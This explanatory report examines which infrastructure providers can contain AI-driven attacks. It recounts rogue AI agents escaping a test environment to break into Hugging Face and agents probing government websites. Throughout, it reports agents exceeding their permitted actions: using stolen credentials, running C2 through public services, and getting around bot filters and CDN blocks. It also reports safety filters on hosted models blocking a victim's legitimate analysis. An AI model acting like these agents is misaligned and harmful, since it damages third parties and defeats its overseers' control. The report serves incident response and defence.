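# Infrastructure Chokepoints for Stopping AI-Driven Attacks: Cloud, Content-Delivery and Operating-System Providers

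## Where an attack can be stopped, and who controls each point

An attack over the internet runs on machines, networks and software that mostly belong to neither the attacker nor the victim. The attacker rents or steals a computer to work from. Traffic from that computer crosses several carriers' networks and often passes through a company that screens visitors for the target. Any of these points is a chokepoint if one or a few firms run it, the attack has to pass through or depend on it, and the firm in charge can slow or stop the attack there.

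Cloud companies, carriers and operating-system makers have long used their control over infrastructure to fight spam, floods of junk traffic and malicious software. They now also face AI-driven attacks, in which AI agents choose and carry out most of the steps, whether or not a person ordered the attack. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to direct a task. The model selects an action, such as requesting a web page or running a command, other software carries it out and returns the result, and the model selects the next action. Infrastructure firms can mainly offer containment, which means keeping an attack from spreading or continuing. Whoever runs the target is still largely responsible for preventing attacks, by fixing the flaws they exploit, and for repairing the damage.

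### Three kinds of AI-driven attack

In the most familiar kind of attack, a criminal directs the agents. The fullest account of a recent case is Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, was scanning the web for copies of Cairn, an open-source program that sets AI agents to work on a problem, that had been left open to the internet. From about October 2, 2026, he found about two dozen in malicious use and could watch their agents work. The most prolific operator, a Chinese speaker, had started on September 25 with instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters. By mid-October the agents had targeted more than 1,200 e-commerce sites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan, and had broken into websites of more than 100 companies, including the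 farm equipment maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins.

A successful break-in typically took around 23 hours of probing. Fagerland estimated that the AI use cost roughly $5,000, or about $50 per successful break-in. The extent of the harm is unclear. Deere found no sign that the intruder had reached sensitive information, and Reuters could not establish how much data left the victims' systems. This operator was not alone. In *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*, Arghire (2026) counts at least three groups that used Cairn for theft or for lasting access to victims' systems. Earlier, in September, the Israeli firm Gambit Security documented agent-driven break-ins at 25 companies, in which the thieves took at least 600,000 credit card records.

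A rogue agent is an AI agent acting outside what its operator intended or permitted, so nobody ordered the attack. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had warned over 100 organizations of possible intrusions by agents it was testing before release (Sabin, 2026, *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation*). Some of the agents in such incidents had routine tasks unrelated to security. One was looking for Canadian divorce records from the early 1900s and, when it ran into obstacles, began testing for security flaws as another way to get the records.

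Worms, which predate the web, are programs that copy themselves from one machine to the next without anyone choosing the targets. An AI worm uses a language model to work out how to enter each new machine, instead of repeating a fixed method as an ordinary worm does. Researchers have built AI worms in controlled experiments.

These attacks differ in who can stop them. A rogue agent usually has a developer who is willing and able to stop it, so the hard part is noticing the behaviour and finding out whose agent it is. A criminal will not cooperate, but needs accounts, servers and a way to pay for them, which providers can suspend. Self-spreading software may leave no account to close. Each infected machine becomes a new source of attack, and its owner probably doesn't know it is infected.

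### What AI changes for a defender

The agents in the October campaign got into roughly one in twelve of the sites they tried. Each attempt cost only about four dollars, so the attackers could afford a failure rate that would discourage a person working by hand. The successful break-ins alone took about 2,300 hours of probing, but the campaign had run for only about 500 hours by mid-October, so the agents must have worked on several sites at once for much of that time. In *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026), Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, says that agents running day and night at a fraction of the cost of human attackers change the economics of breaking in.

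Twenty-three hours per break-in gives a watchful defender, in principle, most of a day to notice. But an AI agent shortens the pause between steps. It does not sleep, and after a block it can try something else almost immediately, while a defender may still be waiting for a reply from another company's abuse desk. Cloudflare, the biggest company that screens web traffic, believes humans are already too slow to stop the largest floods of traffic. Such attacks "demand fully autonomous defenses", according to its annual threat report as quoted in TechRadar's *'The total industrialization of cyber threats'*. Cloudflare sells such defences, but it is hard to dispute that people cannot respond in time to a flood that peaks within minutes.

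AI agents' ability to adapt may be the most difficult change for infrastructure firms, because it weakens any control that covers only one route. In one of the break-ins that Fagerland watched, the agents found no weakness in a large company's public application. They then searched digital records for related systems, found a control panel open to the internet, and discovered a subtle flaw in how it processed data. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they had made the server run their commands. A filter in front of the main application would not have protected the control panel.

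The techniques are mostly old. The agents in the rogue incidents used stolen login details and exposed access keys and got around bot detection, as human hackers have done for decades. Jack Cable, co-founder of the security company Corridor and one of the researchers who documented these incidents, described the hacks to Sabin as "quite limited, quite rudimentary". Fagerland was more impressed by the control-panel attack, which he called "not script kiddie stuff", meaning beyond an amateur with borrowed tools. The two men were looking at different agents with different orders, so both may be right. Tricking a server into running commands is also an old kind of attack, even when finding the flaw takes skill. Even a clever agent's requests still leave from some computer and cross the same networks as everybody else's.

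### The first control point: the model

The first place to stop an attack is the model that makes the agent's decisions. If the agent calls a hosted model, which runs on the provider's own machines and is reached over the internet, the provider sees more of the attack than anyone else along its path, because it receives the agent's instructions and the results of each action in plain text. It can refuse a request, suspend the account, or revoke the access key, the secret code that identifies a customer's software. Revoking a credential, certificate or software signature means cancelling it so that systems stop accepting it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are in this position for their own models, as are Chinese developers such as DeepSeek for the models they host.

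None of this works when the attacker runs downloadable weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and some developers publish them for anyone to copy. A criminal can download them and run the model on any sufficiently powerful machine. The developer never receives the requests, so it can't see or refuse them. It also can't recall the copies, and a user with some skill can retrain one to stop declining harmful tasks. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Forlini that attackers can choose open models that are similarly capable to closed ones and cheaper, though potentially harder to set up.

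Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued on such grounds that governments may need to restrict the distribution of open models. Others reply that open models help defenders more than attackers. They can cite an intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, when the company used a Chinese open model after a closed one had refused to help with its defence. Either way, restricting future releases would not remove weights that people have already downloaded from circulation.

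Even if an attacker has not downloaded a model's weights, a cut-off by one provider may not stop them. The October campaign appeared to use both DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude Code. Claude Code is a program for running agents that users can connect to other firms' models, so its use does not show how much of the work went through Anthropic's servers. An attacker who uses two providers can continue with one after the other cuts them off. Attackers can also steal accounts, and suspending a stolen account cuts off its rightful owner too. That same month, an attacker broke into the accounts of 1.4% of the users of OpenCode, an AI coding platform, and spent their money, in some cases as much as $1,700.

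An attacker still needs hardware to run a model's weights, though. The most capable open models need servers with many specialized chips, which most attackers would have to rent or hijack. So when a developer loses control of a model, some of that control passes to the company that owns the hardware.

### From the rented server to the target

**Cloud and hosting companies** own the computers that attackers rent, and often the ones they hijack. They know who opened an account and how that customer paid, and they can see how hard a machine is working and where its traffic goes. They don't usually look inside a customer's programs or encrypted connections. They can throttle a machine's network connection, disconnect, suspend or delete the machine, or close the account.

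Three American firms take most of this market. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon Web Services had 26% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Alibaba, the largest Chinese provider, had 4%. These are shares of $168 billion in business spending, and the share of attacks that start on each company's machines may be quite different. An attacker who expects questions from Amazon can use a small host that asks none, and there are many hosts in the 39% of the market outside the top three.

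The agent next needs the target's address, which it can get from the **domain name system**. This system translates a name such as example.com into the numeric address of a server. Three kinds of organization share control of it. A registrar sells the name, a registry keeps the master list for an ending (Verisign for .com, the state-backed CNNIC for China's .cn), and a resolver answers individual lookups. Blocking a lookup rarely protects the target, since the agent may already have the numeric address. Defenders can use the system more effectively against command and control (C2), the channel attackers need to send instructions to compromised machines and collect results. Malicious software often finds this channel by looking up a domain name. A registry can suspend that name or point it to a sinkhole, a server that defenders run to receive traffic meant for the attacker.

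**Carriers** move traffic between networks. Each packet of data shows its source and destination addresses, but encryption hides most of its contents. A carrier can therefore see which machines are communicating and how much data they send, but can seldom read the data. This is enough to recognize a denial-of-service attack, which floods a service with traffic to make it unusable, but it doesn't help much against an agent whose requests resemble those of a person using a browser. The carrier's tools are also imprecise because it can see so little. It can throttle traffic or set a null route, which discards everything to or from an address. If a hundred customers of a hosting company share that address, the null route takes them all offline.

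Close to the target, traffic for many websites reaches **a content-delivery network (CDN)**, a worldwide set of servers that receives visitors' requests for websites and passes them on. HTTP Archive's *CDN* (2025) says that CDNs intercept requests and can insert or change parts of the exchange. To do so, the CDN normally ends the visitor's encrypted connection on its own server, reads the request, and opens a second connection to the website. Cloudflare, for instance, estimates search engines' market shares from the "referer" line in web requests, which gives the page a visitor came from. Encryption hides this line from carriers.

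A CDN can read requests to a website, so it can run a web application firewall (WAF), a filter that blocks requests matching rules for known attacks. It can also slow down suspicious visitors or require them to prove they are human. The risk is blocking legitimate traffic, software or customers by mistake, which is called a false positive. When a CDN applies a rule for all its customers, the rule protects more websites, but its mistakes also affect more of them.

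How much of the web this covers depends on the measure. According to W3Techs' *Usage statistics and market share of Cloudflare*, Cloudflare is in front of 24.7% of all websites and 84.4% of those with a known reverse proxy, a server that answers on a site's behalf. Among the thousand most popular sites, its share of those with a known reverse proxy is 60.5%, according to W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Cloudflare for websites* (2026). HTTP Archive, which counts page requests on a sample that leans towards popular sites, found that Cloudflare delivers 58% of the pages that CDNs deliver and Google 21%. By the same count, CDNs deliver 35% of main web pages overall and 71% for the top thousand sites.

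Gaps in CDN coverage matter as much as the concentration among providers. At the end of 2025, W3Techs (2025) detected none of the reverse proxies it monitors on 74.5% of websites. Large sites are much better covered than small ones. An attacker may also bypass a CDN by finding the IP address of the server behind it, unless that server accepts connections only from the CDN.

The last point is the target machine's **operating system**, the base software on which all other programs run. Its maker can act on the programs inside the device, which nobody on the network can do. Depending on the system and its settings, the maker receives reports about crashes, installed software and suspected malware. It can ship a repair, revoke the signature that marks a program as trusted, or disable and delete the program remotely.

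The usual figures for operating-system market share come from Statcounter, whose *Frequently Asked Questions* says it records page views on more than a million websites. The figures measure web browsing, so a phone in constant use counts for more than an idle office computer, and servers hardly appear. In July 2026 Android had 41.44% across all devices and Windows 27.59%, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *半年下跌7.4个百分点！Windows全球操作系统份额跌至27.59%* (2026). Windows had 34.99% in January. People probably don't replace their computers quickly enough to explain that drop, so differences of a few points deserve little weight. On desktops alone, Windows had 56.55% in June, according to Krčmář's *Podíl Windows na desktopu klesl poprvé pod 60 %, hlásí StatCounter*. MobiLoud (2026) gives Android 68.5% and Apple's iOS 31.3% of mobile web traffic for January to September.

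Two large groups of machines are outside these firms' reach. Most servers run Linux, a free system that many organizations distribute and none controls, so nobody can remove a program from all of them. In China, most Android phones come without Google's services, which Google needs to remove an app. Huawei has gone further by selling all its new devices since 2025 with its own system, HarmonyOS NEXT, according to Safekipedia's *Usage share of operating systems*.

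### The control points and their owners

| Control point | Main firms, with shares where available | What the firm can see | What it can do | How an attacker gets around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted AI model | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google; DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai | Instructions, results and replies in plain text | Refuse requests, throttle or suspend accounts, revoke keys | Downloaded weights, a second provider, stolen accounts |
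| Cloud and hosting | Haranas: Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, Oracle 4%, Alibaba 4%; Tencent, Huawei and Baidu about 1% each | Account and payment details, machine load, traffic destinations | Throttle, disconnect, suspend or delete machines; close accounts | Small or careless hosts, hijacked machines |
| Domain names | Verisign (.com), CNNIC (.cn); registrars such as GoDaddy and Alibaba; resolvers of Google and Cloudflare | Registration records; names that machines look up | Suspend a name, refuse a lookup, redirect to a sinkhole | Numeric addresses, many spare names |
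| Carriers | Lumen, Arelion, NTT, Cogent; China Telecom, China Unicom, China Mobile | Mainly addresses and volumes | Throttle, set null routes | Low-volume traffic that looks ordinary |
| CDN | W3Techs: Cloudflare on 24.7% of websites; W3Techs, late 2025: Amazon CloudFront 1.6%, Fastly 0.9%, Akamai 0.8%, China's Wangsu under 0.1% | Decrypted requests to its customers' sites | Slow, challenge or block visitors; apply filter rules to many sites | Sites without a CDN, direct connection to the server |
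| Operating system | 凤凰网, all devices: Google's Android 41.44%, Microsoft's Windows 27.59%; also Apple's iOS and macOS, Huawei's HarmonyOS | Reports on software, crashes and malware, depending on settings | Ship repairs, revoke signatures, disable or delete programs | Linux servers, devices without updates |

Several companies appear at more than one of these points. Google offers AI models, cloud machines, domain lookups and content delivery, and makes Android. Cloudflare is both a registrar and a CDN, and it handled domain lookups for about 26.9 million names under generic endings such as .com in December 2025, according to a count posted to a mailing list of ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system. Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, entered Synergy's list of the top ten cloud providers for the first time in the third quarter of 2026. A company present at several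 points can in principle match what it sees at one with what it sees at another.

But most attacks involve more than one company's infrastructure. The CDN in front of a victim's website can read a hostile request and the address that sent it, but only the host of the sending machine knows which customer was renting it. The host may see nothing odd in a machine that makes ordinary-looking web requests around the clock. Unless one of them shares its evidence with the other, the agent can carry on from a new address after the CDN blocks the old one.

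## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: an attack spread across many hosts

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had ordered the attack. The agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and they guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers. They had no servers of their own, so they worked through other people's accounts and machines, and through free services that programmers use every day. As a result, at least half a dozen organizations carried part of the attack.

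### From the first alert to the last shutdown

Most of the dates come from a technical report that OpenAI published on August 26. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted the company's security staff to unusual scanning inside its research network. They traced it to an ExploitGym run, in which agents were leaving messages for one another on an internal service meant for downloading software. The staff on call advised that the run could continue.

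A week later, the agents' activity overloaded that service and it went down. On July 5, responders found an unauthorized user on it and other signs of an administrator-level break-in. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running early the next day. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on July 7, and by 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents were on the internet.

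Over the next three days they collected what they needed from systems and data that other people had left exposed. On July 9 they took over a customer's container (a self-contained software environment) at the cloud company Modal. The same day they found a leaked login for a storage account at a firm that OpenAI calls Organization 1. On July 10 they found 14 working access tokens (secret codes that stand in for a user's password) in a public dataset on Hugging Face.

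The attackers were running commands on a Hugging Face machine by the afternoon of Saturday, July 11. In under 13 hours they went from that machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines, and they eventually ran commands on 41 machines. They copied four private code repositories and some private test data. Hugging Face cut off their access on Monday, July 13, and their last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC that day, according to Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026).

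Hugging Face made the attack public on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company knew that an AI agent system had run the whole intrusion, but not which model the system used. The next day OpenAI, as an ordinary customer, asked whether the break-in had affected its data.

On July 19, at 12:03 UTC, a new alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own research network, where agents were still breaking into one system after another. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37, but had not yet found a connection to Hugging Face. They found it on July 20, and OpenAI announced it on July 21.

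Shutting down the models took longer. By July 23, staff had reported that every job using the family of research models behind most of the attack had ended, and OpenAI had locked away the weights. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. On July 29 it shut down a little-used version that the earlier search had missed. Although OpenAI controlled these systems and wanted the models off, it took nine days after linking them to the attack to shut down the last one.

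### Command and control through ordinary services

OpenAI's agents sent their command-and-control (C2) instructions through legitimate public services. If they had used a rented server or a domain registered for the purpose, defenders could have seized it.

One command-and-control (C2) channel ran through Hugging Face's own platform. A small program on the compromised machines fetched a file of commands from a public dataset every five seconds, carried out any new ones, and uploaded the results to the same dataset. At that rate, a machine makes 17,280 requests a day, in a regular pattern that monitoring software can recognize. But the requests went to Hugging Face's own website, which is on no list of malicious addresses and which the company's machines have good reason to contact. Because Hugging Face hosted the channel, it could have read the commands and deleted the dataset if it had known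 which of its public datasets to look at.

The container on Modal was the agents' main base outside OpenAI. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), describes it as a "control, staging, and egress base for the entire campaign", egress meaning outgoing traffic. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, said that a customer had set up an interface through which anyone on the internet could run code in the container, and that the agents had not broken into Modal's platform itself (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). From Modal's perspective, the container was therefore working as the customer had configured it.

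The storage account belonged to a user of Organization 1 whose login had ended up in a public archive of pasted text. From July 9 to July 13, the agents used the account to store stolen credentials, attack files and replies from other services. The login was valid, so Organization 1 would have had to compare the uploads with that customer's usual activity to notice anything wrong.

The agents also sent traffic from the Modal container through short-lived tunnels, which give a public address to a machine that is otherwise unreachable. They returned results through paste services, where anyone can post text, and through webhooks, which are web addresses that accept data from other programs. Intelliway counts over 100 receiving addresses at one service that captures web requests.

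| Service the agents used | Who ran it | What the owner could see | What the owner could have cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public dataset used for C2 | Hugging Face | Commands and results, the accounts that wrote them, a request every five seconds | The dataset, the accounts, their tokens |
| Storage account | Organization 1 | Uploaded files, the login, the sender's address | The leaked login, the files, the whole account |
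| Container | Modal and its customer | Modal: machine load and connections. The customer: code sent to the open interface | Modal: the container or its outgoing traffic. The customer: the interface |
| Tunnels | Tunnel providers | Addresses at each end, traffic volume, sometimes the contents | Each tunnel, for as long as it existed |
| Paste services | Site operators | The text, unless encrypted, and the sender's address | Single posts, or posts from one address |
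| Webhooks | Operators of the receiving services | All data sent to each address, unless encrypted | The receiving addresses |

Each owner could have removed its own piece with little harm to anyone else, except where a real customer shared the account or container. Blocking an entire paste or webhook service would also have been quick, but it would have disrupted the work of every programmer who relies on it. Removing individual pieces might not have stopped the attack for long, because a new tunnel or webhook takes seconds to create and Hugging Face described the C2 as "self-migrating", meaning that it moved to new places without human action.

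### Why no single owner saw the whole attack

Hugging Face had the best view of the damage but could not see where the agents' decisions came from. OpenAI ran the models and could have read the agents' reasoning and actions at the source. But it acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring did not then cover every research run in which models used tools. Other providers each held only part of the evidence. Stolen secrets sat in one customer's storage at Organization 1, Modal hosted a busy container, and a paste service held a few blocks of text among everything else users posted that day.

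Reconstructing the attack required records from more than one host. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, roughly 160 an hour. According to HiddenLayer, an AI security company, it did this by combining its own logs with the agents' logs from the outside launchpad. Hugging Face and OpenAI each dated events from the logs they had, and their two accounts, the main ones available, don't quite agree. In Hugging Face's account, as given in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents first ran a command with full administrator rights in an outside container at 04:01 UTC on July 9. OpenAI's earliest confirmed case on Modal is at 11:34.

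A provider watching for damage would also have found little. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent ran every destructive cloud command as a simulation, which changes nothing (Fortune, 2026). This removed one of the signals that usually prompt a cloud company to respond.

At first, the public accounts did not help other firms check their own records. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI had named Modal before July 29, when *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* (Nolan, 2026) identified it. OpenAI's technical report still does not name Organization 1.

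### How revoked credentials linked the two investigations

Hugging Face contained the intrusion by fixing the flaws the agents had used to get in, rebuilding the compromised machines, and revoking the credentials the agents had stolen. Revocation works well against an attack from many hosts. The service that issued a token checks it when someone uses it, so cancelling the token locks out everyone who holds a copy, whatever machine they use. Hugging Face did not need Modal's help to do this, or even need to know of Modal's part in the attack. Legitimate users must get new tokens, but this is much less disruptive than losing an account.

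Revoking credentials, however, does not recover files that an intruder has already copied. An intruder that has stolen the key a system uses to issue credentials can also make new ones until the owner replaces that key. Revocation at Hugging Face did not stop the agents themselves, which kept attacking OpenAI's network for another six days.

On July 20, OpenAI's responders searched files they had saved from the Organization 1 account and found Hugging Face credentials. They contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials revoked and learned that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own break-in. The two companies were therefore probably investigating the same attacker. Hugging Face said its investigation had also found the Organization 1 account and the network name of OpenAI's internal download service. Willison (2026) describes this exchange in *Now we have a timeline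 of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which draws on a talk by OpenAI at the Black Hat security conference.

A credential is better for matching cases than an internet address, which thousands of customers may share. It is a long, random code, so two investigators will not find the same one by coincidence. The firms could even compare scrambled versions without revealing a secret that still works. In July, though, nobody had planned a comparison. The match came up in conversation when OpenAI called to ask for a credential to be revoked, three days after it had called about its own data. Hugging Face may already have had OpenAI's network name in its files, but it is unclear when its investigators found the name or whether they recognized whose it was.

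### Why hosted models would not analyse the attack

Hugging Face detected the intrusion partly by using a language model to sort security alerts. It then wanted AI agents to go through the attackers' log, work out the order of events, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. It first tried leading hosted models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests.

The filters blocked the analysis because it meant submitting large amounts of genuine attack commands and C2 material. An attacker who wants help with a break-in submits much the same text, and the provider can't easily tell from it who is asking or why. This was a false positive, and it blocked the victim during an emergency. The agents had not been blocked in this way because OpenAI had switched off some of their safeguards for the test, to measure the models' full capabilities.

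Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the days the company would usually have expected. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials in the log on the company's own machines. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it, and says that the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

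Providers can reduce the problem by checking who their customers are. OpenAI offers stronger cyber capabilities to vetted defenders through a program called Daybreak, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). This helps companies that applied before they were attacked. A company that discovers a break-in on a Saturday night and hasn't applied still needs a model it can use immediately, and not every victim has the hardware to run its own.

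### Which earlier action could have ended it

The June 27 alert came two weeks before the intrusion, and letting the run continue looks bad in hindsight. But stopping that run would probably not have been enough to prevent the intrusion, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to later runs. Preventing it would have required investigating why agents were using a download service to send each other messages. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the messages even on July 5 and 6.

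The better chance to prevent the intrusion came on July 7. By then OpenAI knew that its test agents had gained administrator control of a shared service, and it stopped the tests. It fixed the flaw it had found, restricted the service, and restarted the tests. Agents were back on the internet within about a day. Keeping the tests off until the agents had no shared service to attack would have delayed some research, but it would very likely have prevented the intrusion.

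Horatau (2026), a security engineer, reaches a similar verdict from the system's design. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* argues that OpenAI isolated the agents from each other but let all of them reach one component with network access, a mistake that security teams have known about for decades. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' ability to find unknown flaws. Both accounts can be true, but OpenAI's is a weaker excuse after July 5, because by then the company had seen the agents use that ability on the same service.

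OpenAI also says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That seems plausible, since the system reads the agents' reasoning, which openly described what they were doing. But an alert helps only if the people who respond to it stop the run, and those who responded on June 27 did not stop it.

The outside firms had chances too, though smaller ones:

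- **Hugging Face** could have searched its own public datasets for its own users' tokens. The agents found 14 of them there on the morning of July 10 and uploaded the first attack file about 19 hours later. In May, agents in an unrelated OpenAI run had already found six other exposed tokens, so a thorough search would have had to cover more than one dataset.
- Hugging Face could also have reacted sooner over the weekend. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. A response in the first hours of July 11 might have kept the agents to a few machines.
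- **Modal, or its customer,** had almost two days between the first takeover of the container and the first theft of credentials from Hugging Face's systems. Closing the open interface would have cost the agents their main base. They had another way out through OpenAI's download service, however, and used both routes to fetch the same private file on July 12.
- **Organization 1** could have cancelled a login that was already public. The agents would have needed somewhere else to keep their files.

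Each of these steps would have slowed the agents or limited what they took. Only OpenAI could have stopped all the agents at once, because every agent relied on OpenAI's machines to decide what to do next, whichever host it was working through.

### OpenAI's central halt system

In July, OpenAI had no quick way to use that power across its research. It has since built a system called Control Room, which connects the research jobs that use its models and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. The system is one of several layers of protection in the company's current approach, set out on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

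凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026) describes the steps. A monitoring model examines a research model's reasoning and actions. If it finds a problem, it raises an alarm or pauses the job, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and rejects the request if it does not. The 35-second delay arises because this software stores recent permissions temporarily, and OpenAI is working to shorten it. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software rejects all requests that Control Room governs until the system is working again. The safeguard covers all research jobs that use OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company is extending it to others. Its public services have separate emergency arrangements.

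The check is part of the software that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to include a way to stop an experiment. That would have mattered in July, when staff had to find and end jobs across the research network.

The 35 seconds are counted from when the order is given, and people can take much longer than that to give it. On September 20, a research agent sent questions to an outside chatbot from an environment that should have had no such connection. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person was investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. In August, OpenAI had told its teams to pause an activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, at least for the most serious alerts. Its monitoring system now stops a job automatically when it detects that a model has reached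 the internet.

A halt also does not remove what the agents have already put on other systems. If OpenAI had cut off its models on July 12, the small program on Hugging Face's machines would have kept checking its dataset every five seconds, and the stolen files would have stayed in the storage account. Hugging Face and Organization 1 would still have had to clean up their systems.

Control Room also cannot stop other developers' models or downloaded weights, because it works only where OpenAI's software decides whether a model may produce its next output. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, it thought an open model might be driving the agents. If one had been, Hugging Face and whichever hosts noticed their own part in the attack would have had to stop the agents themselves.

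## AI agents at government websites: telling permitted automation from attack

In May and June 2026, weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face, AI agents looking up public information began testing government and university websites for security flaws when ordinary requests failed. CDNs have difficulty judging whether such agents are attacking, because most of what they request is open to any visitor.

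### What the agents reached, and whose they were

Transluce, a nonprofit AI safety organization, and the security company Corridor found these incidents in public records. The agents sent many of their requests through outside services that fetch web pages for users, including a security scanner and a Portuguese web archive, and those services kept copies. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) described attempts on three sites. A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) added two more. The table also includes an Australian portal that the government and OpenAI disclosed.

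| Site | Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What they reached | Whose agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico digital library | May 25–26 | Tried to fetch a file, then looked for flaws | No sign of a break-in | Unknown |
| Data USA, which presents US government data | May 28 | Tried several attacks after ordinary requests failed | No sign of a break-in | Linked to OpenAI |
| Library and Archives Canada | May 28 and June 9 | 899 requests about old divorce records, 13 of them attacks | No sign of a break-in | Not firmly attributed |
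| US Department of Education | June 17 | Over 200,000 requests for school statistics, with a basic attack among them | Public data only | Signs of OpenAI |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | June 20–21 | Repeated attempts to get health statistics | A less protected server | OpenAI, confirmed |
| Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service | June or July | Got behind the public portal | Unpublished totals, no personal records | OpenAI, confirmed |

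The Australian attributions are the firmest. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admitted that its models had accessed government websites without authorization during training and evaluation, and apologized. Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* lists four bodies: the two in the table, New South Wales's crime statistics office and Victoria's health department. One of the models' tasks was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions.

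The Data USA activity is linked to OpenAI because its targets, tactics and timing match those of a group of agents OpenAI has acknowledged as its own. At the Department of Education, more than 10,000 requests carried a tag beginning with "oai". Anyone can add such a tag, so it is weak evidence of who sent the requests. Their purpose is clearer, because almost all of them fit one question in DeepSearchQA, a Google test of how well agents find obscure facts online. Canada reported no indication that anyone had compromised its systems, according to Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026).

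The Medicare portal held totals on health spending and drug subsidies. OpenAI told the Australian government that an agent had accessed infrastructure behind the public pages, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since become public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the access to July 18, but OpenAI and *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website* (Compton, 2026) date it to June.

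Cloudflare's CDN blocked two of the agents' attempts to attack the Institute of Health and Welfare's site, according to *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm* (Deutscher, 2026). The agents then turned to a server that developers use to test changes, and got past its bot filters. Deutscher seems to treat the institute's site and the Medicare portal as one, but the research she cites concerns the institute.

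Cable and colleagues saw no successful use of a security flaw there, but warned that their records were incomplete. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) found in *Rogue Agents Investigation* that agents had reached test servers. Both findings can be true, because an agent can reach a poorly guarded server without exploiting a flaw. Majid and colleagues also found that some records were gone or inaccessible, so public evidence alone cannot rule out access to sensitive data.

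Cloudflare's blocks worked only on the route they covered. Two old and inexpensive fixes are to take the test server off the public internet or to give it the same protection as the main site.

### Late notices from OpenAI and Anthropic

Australia learned of the access from OpenAI, whose reviewers found the activity in mid-August. The company notified the affected bodies between September 10 and 24, sending the first notice to a government department's general email address. Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" and announced an inquiry that would also examine why Australian agencies had missed the breach.

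The same review led to the notices to more than 100 organizations. OpenAI notifies an organization when a model has bypassed the organization's security controls without authorization or affected the availability of its systems, and it also does so when in doubt. The cases include bypassed access controls, the use of exposed credentials, attempts to insert commands into a site's queries, access to the internal workings of running software, and agents posting on other people's websites. The figure is therefore not a count of break-ins, and OpenAI stresses that a notice does not mean an agent reached private information.

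Finding these cases afterwards is expensive. Zahn reports that OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of logs with some 7,000 specialized chips, which costs more than half a million dollars a day. AI reviewers narrow the results before human investigators look at each case. After a month, OpenAI had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face intrusion, which its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes as the most severe case the company has identified.

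Anthropic found similar behaviour in its own models. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

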